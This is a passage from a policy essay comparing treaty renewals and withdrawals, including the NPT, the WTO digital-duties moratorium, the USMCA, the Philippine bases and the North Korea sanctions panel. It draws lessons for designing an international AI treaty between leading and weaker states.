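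By then the text had shrunk from thirteen pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the last version with the first. The material that had gone included:

- the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons;
- criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals;
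- references to no-first-use, a successor to New START and a moratorium on producing fissile material;
- the strongest wording on legally binding security assurances;
- North Korea's nuclear programme and the safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant;
- a commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

The first deletion bears most directly on the 1995 bargain. The weaker parties had agreed to make the treaty permanent on the understanding that this did not make the five arsenals permanent too. In 2026 they could not keep a sentence saying so, even in a document with no legal force.

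The president's drafts had also proposed that the nuclear-weapon states present their national reports for interactive discussion in every review cycle. Elbahtimy writes that the final version required this only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which probably meant one without outside organisations. On the last day the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to taking one part of the package alone, so even the weakened reform failed.

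The non-nuclear states did win one argument, over the test ban. The United States tried to remove the language supporting the ban, but the great majority of members insisted on keeping it. The last draft called on nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test-ban treaty and maintain their testing moratoriums. An isolated nuclear-weapon state can therefore lose a dispute over wording, although this loss had little effect because the document was not adopted.

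Mark Goodman, in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), attributes the failure to Iran. He argues that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as it had in 2015 and 2022, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. In remarks carried by The Straits Times, Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies, accusing them of undermining the treaty, frustrating disarmament and expanding their arsenals while most countries worked in good faith.

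Goodman better explains why the conference adopted nothing, because the US delegation said it was ready to join a consensus on the last draft and Iran's objection was the most visible remaining obstacle. ICAN better explains why the draft contained so little. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove passages that would have committed them to specific steps. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames both the war and the five states' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

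Goodman's comparison with 2015 also needs qualifying, because the Middle East zone was part of the 1995 package as well as a regional issue. Keeping the zone off the agenda would have made it easier to agree on a final document by excusing the sponsors of the 1995 resolution from one of the commitments that had helped them win the extension.

If Iran had given way, the parties would have had a consensus document, but the weaker ones would have gained very little from it. Elbahtimy noticed widespread indifference to the last draft among the treaty's traditional supporters. The European Leadership Network noted after the conference that the non-aligned states and the New Agenda Coalition had made significant concessions. Neither group had an extension vote it could use to demand something in return.

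### The prohibition treaty

Some non-nuclear states had already tried to press the five from outside the NPT. After 2010 they campaigned on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, but the campaign got little recognition in the 2015 draft. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from making, possessing, using or threatening to use them. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and more than seventy states have joined.

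NPT review conferences work by consensus, so a single state can block the final text. To avoid this, the states campaigning for a ban negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the UN under rules that allowed a vote. But the treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. It therefore imposes no obligations on the states the campaigners wanted to change.

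The nuclear-weapon states have not ignored the prohibition treaty. Potter and Bidgood report that at the 2025 preparatory meeting, an innocuous statement on disarmament education lost support because some delegations suspected it was a covert way to promote the treaty. Governments do not usually oppose a statement on such grounds if they think the treaty is irrelevant. The treaty may affect opinion in allied countries over time, but since its adoption in 2017 the nuclear-weapon states have modernised their forces and New START has lapsed.

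The prohibition treaty could still improve the weaker parties' alternative to staying in the NPT. A state that threatens to leave the NPT invites suspicion that it wants a bomb. A member of the prohibition treaty could leave the NPT and still be legally bound not to build one, which would make the threat easier to defend. No state has tried this, and most would hesitate to weaken the treaty that restrains their neighbours.

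### Did permanence cost the weaker parties their leverage?

The argument that it did relies on timing. The nuclear-weapon states made concessions in the months before the 1995 decision, then neglected the promises that had no deadline. By 2026 they were removing old commitments from a draft, and the other parties could do no more than express disappointment. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their obligations if the five neglected theirs, but there was no extension vote to back up her warning.

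But disarmament was slow before 1995 too. In the final declaration of 1975, the parties expressed serious concern that the nuclear arms race was continuing unabated. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed to produce declarations mainly because the parties disagreed over disarmament. The world's arsenals grew to a peak of roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986, sixteen years into the treaty's first term. Even in 1990, with the extension decision only five years away, the non-nuclear states could not get agreement on a test ban.

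This is roughly what one would expect if a vote twenty-five years away has little influence until it is near. On that reading, the weaker parties never had steady leverage, and in 1995 they gave up the occasional leverage they would have had as a vote approached.

It is not clear that rolling extension would have made the nuclear-weapon states keep the promises they broke. Under the fifteen-year periods that South African officials considered, the next vote would have been eleven years away when the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a loss that distant counts for less than a third of its full value. Rolling extension is more likely to have prevented Russia from withdrawing its ratification of the test ban in 2023, since the 2025 vote would have been less than two years away, but it is doubtful that this would have restrained a government already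 at war in Ukraine.

The American warhead stockpile halved just before the vote and then levelled off. This pattern also seems to fit the leverage argument, but the end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for the fall. The United States withdrew thousands of short-range weapons after 1991, when it no longer expected to fight the Soviet army in Europe. It made another large cut between 2003 and 2009, although no extension vote was ahead and the review conference in the middle of that period failed.

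It is also unclear whether the weaker parties could have carried out a threat to let the treaty lapse. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) notes that in 1968 many people feared dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons within a generation, and argues that the treaty would be extraordinarily difficult to rebuild. A non-nuclear state whose neighbour might build a bomb could lose more from a lapse than the United States or Russia, which would keep their own weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states campaigned hard for the extension, so they also had something to lose, but probably less than many other members.

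A narrower version of the claim seems fair. In 1995 the weaker parties lost the recurring votes in which the nuclear-weapon states needed their support, and neither review conferences nor the prohibition treaty has replaced those votes. The weaker parties might have used later votes to get more promises or firmer deadlines, but the evidence that they could have gotten disarmament is weak.

Comparing one treaty before and after 1995 cannot settle whether an approaching vote influenced the nuclear-weapon states. The Soviet Union had collapsed less than four years before the decision, and thirty-eight states, including China and France, had joined the treaty since the previous conference. Either change could have affected how the nuclear-weapon states behaved. Several of the promises were also new in 1995, so there is no record of how well the five kept them while a vote was approaching.

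Conference results do not help much either. The parties agreed a final declaration at two of the five conferences up to and including 1995, and a substantive document at two of the six since. One more success would give the later group the higher success rate. Better evidence would have to come from unequal treaties whose weaker members kept their right to vote on renewal.

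## Other agreements that came up for renewal between unequal parties

The NPT's members had to decide only once whether to extend the treaty, but five other arrangements came up for renewal while at least one government wanted to change the terms or let the arrangement lapse. They are the international coffee agreements, the US bases in the Philippines, a World Trade Organization (WTO) ban on duties on digital trade, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Deadlines helped the weaker side in some of these disputes, but powerful states also used them.

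### Coffee quotas

The 1962 International Coffee Agreement limited how much each producing country could export, to keep prices up. It ran for about five years. Extending or renegotiating it took two-thirds of the exporting countries' votes and two-thirds of the importing countries' votes. The United States, the largest importer, held enough votes to block a decision alone. If members agreed on neither, the quotas would end and producers would compete on price again.

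By 1983 Brazil had given up about a fifth of its original share. This fits the fallback model, because Brazil sold the most coffee and so had the most to lose from a fall in prices, while a fast-growing producer could make up some of the loss by selling more. But production was shifting anyway, and quotas that ignored the shift would soon have become unworkable.

The agreement also depended on importers to enforce the quotas. The United States accepted higher coffee prices because it feared that unstable prices would ruin Latin American economies during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it would probably not have joined an agreement of indefinite duration. A fixed term therefore helped to bring in the most powerful member, which could later leave easily.

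In July 1989 the members of the International Coffee Agreement suspended its export quotas after failing to agree on how to divide them. The United States wanted more of the milder coffee grown in Central America and an end to cheap sales to countries outside the agreement, but Brazil would not accept a smaller share. Koremenos compares the end of the cartel to a patient stopping treatment after recovering, since prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. Coffee growers had reason to disagree, because the price fell by about half within months. Once its political motive had gone, the United States had much less to lose than the growers did.

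### The American bases in the Philippines

The United States obtained its Philippine bases in 1947 for ninety-nine years, but a 1966 amendment moved the end date to September 1991. The Philippine constitution of 1987 then barred foreign bases and forces after that date unless two-thirds of the Senate approved a new treaty.

The two governments also reviewed the terms about every five years, and American payments rose each time. The United States promised about $100 million a year in 1979, $180 million in 1983 and $481 million in 1988. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that regular renegotiation can make a powerful state pay more. The Philippines was in a strong position because the United States had no equally good site in the region for its fleet.

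In the final negotiation, the Philippines asked for $825 million a year, but its negotiators settled for $203 million and a ten-year lease on the naval base at Subic Bay. The United States offered less because the bases were now worth less to it. The Soviet threat had faded, and the United States had given up Clark Air Base after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo buried it in ash in June 1991.

On 16 September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected the bases treaty, with 12 votes against and 11 of the 16 needed for approval. The last American forces left Subic Bay in November 1992. The threat of refusal was therefore credible, but it did not produce a better offer. The senators who opposed the bases achieved their aim, while President Corazon Aquino's government, which supported the treaty, lost the payments and many jobs. Whether the Philippines gained depends on whether one takes those senators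 or the government to represent the country.

The senators could carry out their threat because the bases stood on Philippine soil. When the agreement expired, the United States lost the legal right to use bases it could not move. A country that hosts data centres for a leading AI state might be in a similar position, but a country that only receives access to a foreign model would itself lose that access if its agreement expired.

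### The WTO ban on digital duties

In May 1998 the WTO's members agreed to keep electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films, free of customs duties. They renewed this moratorium about every two years at ministerial conferences, and each renewal required consensus. The moratorium lapsed after the 1999 and 2003 conferences collapsed over other matters, but members later restored it (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*).

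WTO members gradually made the default for the e-commerce moratorium stricter. eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* compares the wording of three renewals. In 2017 members extended the practice until their next conference. In 2022 they added that if the conference was late, the moratorium would expire on a set date unless they decided otherwise. In 2024 they stated without qualification that the moratorium and the related work programme "will expire on that date", which lets any member stop renewal.

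The United States wanted lasting certainty for its digital exporters, while many developing countries wanted to keep the option of taxing imports as films, books and software moved online. A UN study put the tariff revenue they forgo at nearly $25 billion a year, according to Business Standard's *India should avoid digital tariffs despite WTO moratorium lapse*. The real loss is uncertain, partly because members never agreed whether the moratorium covered the content of a transmission or only the signal carrying it. Duties would also be hard to collect, and no member had imposed any. The moratorium was a political commitment that no country could enforce through the WTO's dispute system.

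In 2022 India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block the moratorium's renewal and gave way only in the conference's final days. The WTO's *Electronic Commerce* records that members promised in return to intensify discussions of the moratorium's scope, definition and impact. India, South Africa and Indonesia led the opposition again in 2024, according to White & Case's *WTO Extends E-Commerce Tariff Moratorium as Broader Negotiations Continue*. That year's decision, set out in the WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), promised more evidence on how the moratorium affected development and asked members to identify gaps in support for poorer countries. As in 1995, the powerful side found promises about process easiest to give. The dissatisfied states obtained studies, meetings and a firmer expiry date, but no money or market access.

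The next conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent but eventually accepted an extension to 31 December 2030. It also agreed to extend for the same period a second moratorium, on complaints against members whose intellectual property rules are lawful but deprive another country of benefits it expected. In statements published in USTR's *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026), the US ambassador said the United States was also prepared to accept new development language, on the digital divide and technical assistance, that went far beyond anything it had been able to accept before.

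Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two-year extension and refused one of nearly five years, and the moratorium expired. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) names them as the only two of 166 members to block the deal. According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14*, Brazil was also demanding progress on agriculture in return. This may explain why the length mattered, since a state that uses each renewal to bargain over something else has fewer chances to do so if renewals come less often.

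The countries that led the opposition in 2022 and 2024 were not the ones that stopped the renewal. India supported an extension to 2030 if the second moratorium lasted as long. It had become a large exporter of digital services, with sales of $328 billion in 2025, and *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026) suggests that this growth may explain the change. South Africa had also softened its position. Like Italy and Switzerland before the 1995 NPT decision, India had less use for the deadline by the time it arrived.

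The participants disagree about who caused the failure. Delegates from Africa, South America and Asia who spoke to the Third World Network on condition of anonymity largely blamed the United States for building its agenda around a permanent ban. American officials blamed Brazil and Türkiye, the two holdouts. Seeking a permanent ban did give other governments something valuable to withhold, but Brazil and Türkiye still refused to agree after the United States dropped that demand.

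The United States kept its offer open until the General Council, the body that runs the WTO between conferences, met on 6–7 May. Türkiye then said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Brazil still opposed one, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). In July the European Union was still calling on members to restore the moratorium. The General Council met again on 5–6 October but took no decision on the moratorium, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

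The United States lost less from the lapse than one might infer from its complaints. It already had promises from most of its major trading partners not to tax digital transmissions, and it organised a separate pledge under which 23 members have charged each other no such duties since 8 May. More than sixty members, not including the United States, are also putting a wider agreement on electronic commerce into effect among themselves. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at the October meeting the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of that agreement, while the EU defended her.

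Developing countries gained the right to charge duties, though as of July few seemed eager to impose them. They lost the work programme, the proposed language on development and the protection from intellectual property complaints. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* adds that the deadlock held up WTO reform, and that the poorest members failed to get longer special treatment for countries that outgrow "least developed" status. Some governments that had been willing to accept the compromise therefore lost out because two others refused it.

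### The North American trade agreement

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) took effect in July 2020 with a sixteen-year term. Article 34.7 required the three governments to review it after six years. If all three had agreed to extend it, a new sixteen-year term would have begun. If any one declined, the agreement would continue, with annual reviews, until it expired on 1 July 2036. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* explains that the three can still extend it at any time before then. A party can withdraw with six months' notice.

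During the original negotiations, the United States asked for the agreement to end after five years unless all three governments renewed it. Canada and Mexico resisted, and the three compromised on a later expiry date. Here the most powerful member wanted the sunset clause, as one would expect of a state that thinks it can get better terms later.

On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to renew the USMCA "in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Canada and Mexico were both ready to extend it. The agreement covers more than $1.6 trillion of trade a year, and a lapse would hurt all three economies, but Canada and Mexico depend on the American market far more than the United States depends on either of theirs.

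US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks would address the USMCA's shortcomings and US trade deficits. He has since objected to Canada's decision to admit more Chinese electric vehicles and widen tariff relief for some Chinese steel and aluminium products. According to The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026), the United States could use the annual reviews to demand concessions on digital trade and on materials from countries such as China.

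By early December the United States had not obtained a final agreement. In November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back" and said he would sign only a deal in Canada's interest (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). Four days later The Canadian Press quoted Greer as saying the United States and Canada were fairly close to an agreement (*U.S. trade chief sees progress in Canada talks, raises China concerns*, 2026). He later said the three governments might reach an interim deal at the G20 summit in mid-December (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

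Even if Canada makes concessions, the sunset clause may not be the reason. The United States taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 per cent, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026), and it can impose some national security tariffs on goods that meet all the agreement's requirements. These tariffs do harm now, while the agreement's expiry is ten years away. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a loss in 2036 counts for about 35 per cent of the same loss today. The refusal to extend the agreement still causes some immediate harm, because a company deciding where to build a factory has to consider the tariffs it might face after 2036.

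The long delay has protected Canada and Mexico from an ultimatum. If the agreement had been due to end in July 2026, they might have had to accept American terms within weeks. The same delay would be less useful to weaker parties trying to pressure a leading AI state, because that state could ignore them for years.

### The panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council set up a panel of eight experts in 2009 to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea, and renewed the panel's mandate every year. Each renewal needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Without a renewal, the panel would close, but the sanctions would stay in force because they have no end date.

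The Security Council had renewed the expert panel's mandate unanimously for fourteen years when the United States proposed another renewal in March 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records that Russia wanted a one-year sunset clause on all the sanctions in return. The other members offered to keep the panel's midterm report confidential and to link the renewal to wider discussions on sanctions and dialogue. Russia vetoed the draft on 28 March, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

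Lifting the sanctions requires a new resolution, so the United States, Britain or France can keep them in place with a veto. Russia wanted the sanctions to expire every year because it could then have ended them by vetoing their renewal. The other members thought giving up the existing rule was too much to ask in return for one more year of the panel.

Russia argued that the panel had become biased and that its work had no value. The United States replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, and several governments accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Russia did not get the sunset clause, but if these governments were right, it had no reason to accept a compromise, because closing the panel freed it from scrutiny by UN investigators.

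The United States said it would look for another way to monitor the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In October 2024, the United States and ten other governments set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The team can publish its findings, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia can dismiss it as the work of its opponents more easily than it could dismiss a panel that included a Russian expert.

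An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its inspectors' mandate expired before the treaty did. A leading state with a veto could block the mandate's renewal, ending inspections while its obligations remained on paper. The drafters could prevent this by giving the inspectors the same term as the obligations they check, or by having their mandate continue unless a majority voted to end it.

### Did the better fallback win?

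The table lists each deadline in the five cases separately, because the same party did not always gain. "Better fallback" means the side that would probably have lost less if the agreement had lapsed.

| Who gained at the deadline | Renewal | Better fallback | Does the model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker or rising parties | Coffee quotas, 1968–1983 | Growing producers | Yes |
| Weaker party | Payments for Philippine bases, 1979–1988 | Philippines, probably | Yes |
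| Weaker party's opponents of the bases | Philippine bases, 1991 | Unclear | Partly: the American offer fell as the bases lost value |
| Powerful party | Coffee quotas, 1989 | United States | Yes |
| Powerful party, in part | North Korea panel, 2024 | Russia | Yes |
| Both sides, modestly | WTO moratorium, 2022 and 2024 | Neither clearly | Cannot tell |
| Nobody clearly | WTO moratorium, 2026 | United States, slightly | No |
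| Not yet settled | USMCA, 2026 | United States | Too early to tell |

The fallback model fits these cases fairly well, but this is an easy test because the estimates of who had the better fallback come partly from the outcomes themselves. If Brazil had kept its coffee share in 1983, one could have said that its size gave it the better fallback. A fair test would use what governments believed before each deadline about their losses, and for most of these cases that would require archival research.

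The clearest failure is the WTO conference of 2026, where the moratorium lapsed even though almost every member preferred the compromise to a lapse. In the simple model, two sides that would both gain from renewal find a way to divide the gain. But Brazil may have expected a better offer later, or valued the principle of short renewals more than anything it was offered. The gain from renewal was probably also small, since the United States had other agreements and nobody was about to charge duties, and a minor disagreement can end an agreement when neither side has much to lose.

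These cases are all well known because somebody contested the renewal, which limits what one can conclude from them. The Security Council renewed the North Korea panel without a dissenting vote for fourteen years, and WTO members extended the moratorium eleven times. If governments sometimes kept a promise because they saw a renewal coming, the best evidence of leverage would be in those quiet years. Looking only at contested cases also makes renewals seem more dangerous than they usually are.

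These agreements also differ from AI in their subjects. None made a leading state limit its most important military or economic technology, and the parties fought mostly over money, market access or the use of territory. A leading AI state would probably resist limits on its own development harder than the United States resisted higher rent at Subic Bay. The cases are few, but they suggest that a deadline tends to help whichever side can better do without the agreement, which is sometimes the weaker one.

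### Everyone's consent or a majority

A simple majority could not have imposed a renewal in any of the five cases. The WTO and the USMCA required every member to agree, the Philippine bases required both countries to agree, and five states could veto the renewal of the North Korea panel. The coffee agreements came closest to majority rule, but their weighted votes let the largest importer block a decision. The 1995 NPT conference is therefore the only case here in which the weaker parties could have outvoted the leading states, although it made its decision without a vote.

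Consent rules helped the weaker parties less than the parties' formal equality suggests. Canada's consent and the United States' count the same under Article 34.7, but the United States could more easily bear the consequences of withholding its own. A veto is most useful to those who would be content without renewal. Russia was in that position in 2024, as were the Philippine senators who wanted the bases closed, but Canada and Mexico were not.

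A majority rule would have saved the WTO moratorium. The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote when members cannot reach consensus, though they almost never hold one. If all 166 members had voted in Yaoundé, 84 votes would have been enough to extend the moratorium, and the United States claimed that 164 members supported doing so. The poorer members would then have received the development language and the matching protection from intellectual property complaints.

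But the United States might not have offered those things if it had needed only a majority. It had 24 co-sponsors for a permanent moratorium, so it would have needed 59 more votes and could have sought them from the members that wanted the least in return. Under consensus, any member could block renewal, so the United States had to keep improving an offer made to all of them. Consensus also let two governments reject that offer for everybody else.

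Weaker parties to an AI treaty would face the same choice with higher stakes, because a consensus rule would also let any leading state end its own limits. A majority red light rule would avoid that, but it would work only if leading states stayed in the treaty after losing a vote. None of the five cases tests whether they would.

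## Cases of withdrawal and threats to withdraw

A state that would lose a vote can still leave, and most withdrawal clauses let it decide whether its reasons are good enough. A government can leave for good, give formal notice and bargain until the notice takes effect, or threaten to leave without giving notice. The clearest case of any of these influencing a stronger state is North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea also had a nuclear weapons programme to bargain with.

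### North Korea's notice

In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called on North Korea to accept special inspections, because its declaration of nuclear material did not match what inspectors had found. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT in three months. The UN Security Council passed a resolution that asked it to comply and urged other governments to help find a solution. According to History News Network, the United States opened direct talks in New York on the basis of that resolution.

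North Korea bargained until 11 June 1993, the day before its notice of withdrawal would have taken effect. *VOA Note #13* (2008), an account of the last two days, describes how American negotiators expected to finish the wording quickly on 10 June but soon found they could not. In their *Joint Statement* (1993), issued the next day, the two governments agreed to continue talking and accepted principles that included assurances against the threat or use of force. North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

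The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993) reported that North Korea had given in to American pressure. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat* objected that the North had not promised to readmit inspectors and might only be buying time. The wording of the statement suspending the withdrawal fits Heritage's view better, since North Korea got its talks and could resume the withdrawal whenever it liked.

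But North Korea gained nothing material from the notice alone. Talks in July 1993 set guidelines for a settlement, and *1994 Agreed Framework* records that a deadlock followed. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon, and the Clinton administration considered an air strike. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea undertook to freeze its plutonium plants and stay in the NPT. The United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime, and to give formal assurances against nuclear attack.

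The United States made these promises because it feared what North Korea would do outside the treaty. It was also preparing to ask the other members to make the NPT permanent, and a first withdrawal would have come at a bad time. Most weaker parties neither have a weapons programme nor want one, so the United States would have little reason to build a reactor for a country such as Costa Rica if it gave notice of withdrawal.

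North Korea also received only part of what it was promised. KEDO, the international consortium responsible for the reactors, poured the first concrete only in August 2002 and never finished either reactor. North Korea had meanwhile broken its own commitments. *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* recounts that American officials confronted it in October 2002 over a uranium enrichment programme, and that KEDO stopped the oil shipments the next month. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the following day.

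North Korea claimed that one day's notice was enough because it had used up the rest in 1993. That is arguable if the 1993 suspension only paused the notice, but if it amounted to revoking the notice, North Korea owed the other parties a fresh three months. The members have never settled the question, and Finke notes that many of them, including the United States, do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea nonetheless tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

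### Iran's threats

Iran has threatened to leave the NPT many times since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in a twelve-day war, but it has not given notice of withdrawal. It first suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* describes this as a signal that Iran would use its nuclear capability as a bargaining chip. That September, Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions despite Iran's warnings that it might leave the treaty. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *War in the Middle East* (Mukhatzhanova 2026) points out that the first war had already severely damaged Iran's nuclear capabilities by then.

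In March, Iranian members of parliament introduced an urgent bill to leave the NPT. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for the parliament's security committee, said the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and asked why the West should object when the United States had left more than sixty international organisations and conventions. Flatoff (2026) notes in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* that the bill appeared just weeks before the treaty's review conference.

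On 8 July Rezaei said that withdrawal from the NPT would probably go on the agenda if the United States attacked again. American forces had struck more than 80 targets that morning, according to Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks* (2026). In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, came closer to saying what would keep Iran in the treaty. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that he urged Washington to accept Iran's terms for ending the war, which were a halt to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade.

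Calls for withdrawal grew during the autumn. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider leaving the treaty. The chairman of the parliament's security committee said members would pass a law quickly once the state had decided, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. But on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran had made no decision, in remarks carried by Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* adds that Iran still accepts its treaty obligations but says the attacks prevent it from following normal inspection procedures.

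Iran's threats to withdraw have produced few visible gains. They did not prevent the sanctions or the second war, and *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026) reports that the IAEA voted on 9 September to refer Iran to the Security Council. The United States did sign a memorandum on ending the war in June, but Iran's control over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz explains that better than a bill in parliament does. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) links the reduced risk of another full-scale attack to the American midterm elections.

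Analysts cited by DW think the threat to withdraw may give Iran more leverage than withdrawing would. This is plausible because leaving would use up the threat and could give Iran's enemies a reason to attack. In an argument summarised in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian also favours staying, because leaving to build a bomb could expose Iran to attack before it had a working deterrent. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly had already invited attack instead of deterring it. The same capability had made North Korea's notice of withdrawal persuasive. One difference is that North Korea's artillery could reach Seoul, which made a strike in 1994 look very dangerous.

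Iran has also never set a date for withdrawal. North Korea's notice gave both sides until 12 June 1993, whereas the United States can wait out an Iranian threat indefinitely. An organisation of pro-government Iranian professors has tried to make the threat harder to dismiss. Its draft law, described in ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*, would make an attack on nuclear sites trigger withdrawal without a parliamentary vote. Such a law might deter an attacker who believed Iran would follow it, but if deterrence failed, Iran would have to leave the treaty even if it was safer inside.

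### Strong states that left

The strong states in these cases left mainly to free themselves from limits. Either side could leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, with six months' notice, on the same kind of grounds as under the NPT. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

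Russia, by then the weaker party, had tried to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty with a threat of its own. In 2000 its parliament approved START II on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The United States left the ABM Treaty anyway on 13 June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. The threat was credible but too small, because Bush valued missile defence more than START II and had already signed a looser arms treaty with Russia in May. The more harmful consequence came in 2018, when President Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

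The United States left the Paris Agreement briefly in 2020 and left again in January 2026. When Trump announced the first exit, he offered to renegotiate, but France, Germany and Italy replied the same day that the agreement could not be renegotiated. So even the most powerful member could not get better terms by leaving. The United States faced no formal penalty, and Finke finds that no other party has followed it out. Staying in did not guarantee that parties met their commitments either, since only 57 of 194 had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

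Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer to what a rising AI power might do. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Under Article XXIII it ran until at least 31 December 1936, and any member could end it on two years' notice without giving reasons. In 1934 Japan asked for equality and the other two refused. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. The treaty then lapsed for all five members, including those that wanted to keep it.

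| Exit | What the state gained | What it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaty, 1936 | Freedom to build more and larger ships | An arms race against two richer naval powers |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | Freedom to build missile defences | The loss of START II, and later new Russian weapons |
| United States, Paris Agreement, 2020 and 2026 | Freedom from reporting duties | Influence and reputation, but no penalty |
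| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | Freedom to build nuclear weapons | The promised reactors, and UN sanctions from 2006 |

None of these exits made another party meet an obligation. Japan misjudged its position most badly. It was rising but still had far less industry than the United States, which authorised a 70 per cent expansion of its fleet in 1940. A state that expects to overtake the leader in AI could make the same mistake, and if it withdrew, the weaker members would lose the treaty's protection whether or not it had judged correctly.

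### Making exit harder

Drafters worried about such departures can narrow the right to leave, but the same clause usually applies to every member.

| Limit on exit | Effect on a leading state | Effect on a weaker party's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | It must defend its decision in public | A broken promise may not count as a reason |
| Long notice | Others have time to prepare | The leader can wait for a change of government |
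| No exit during armed conflict | It cannot leave in order to fight without limits | A state under attack cannot threaten to leave |
| Duties that survive departure | It cannot escape the limits at once | The leader keeps its benefits for a time |

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons combines several of these limits. A member must cite extraordinary events and give twelve months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the conflict ends. If the NPT had the same wartime rule, Iran could not have left during its war with the United States and Israel, and its threats to withdraw would have been even weaker.

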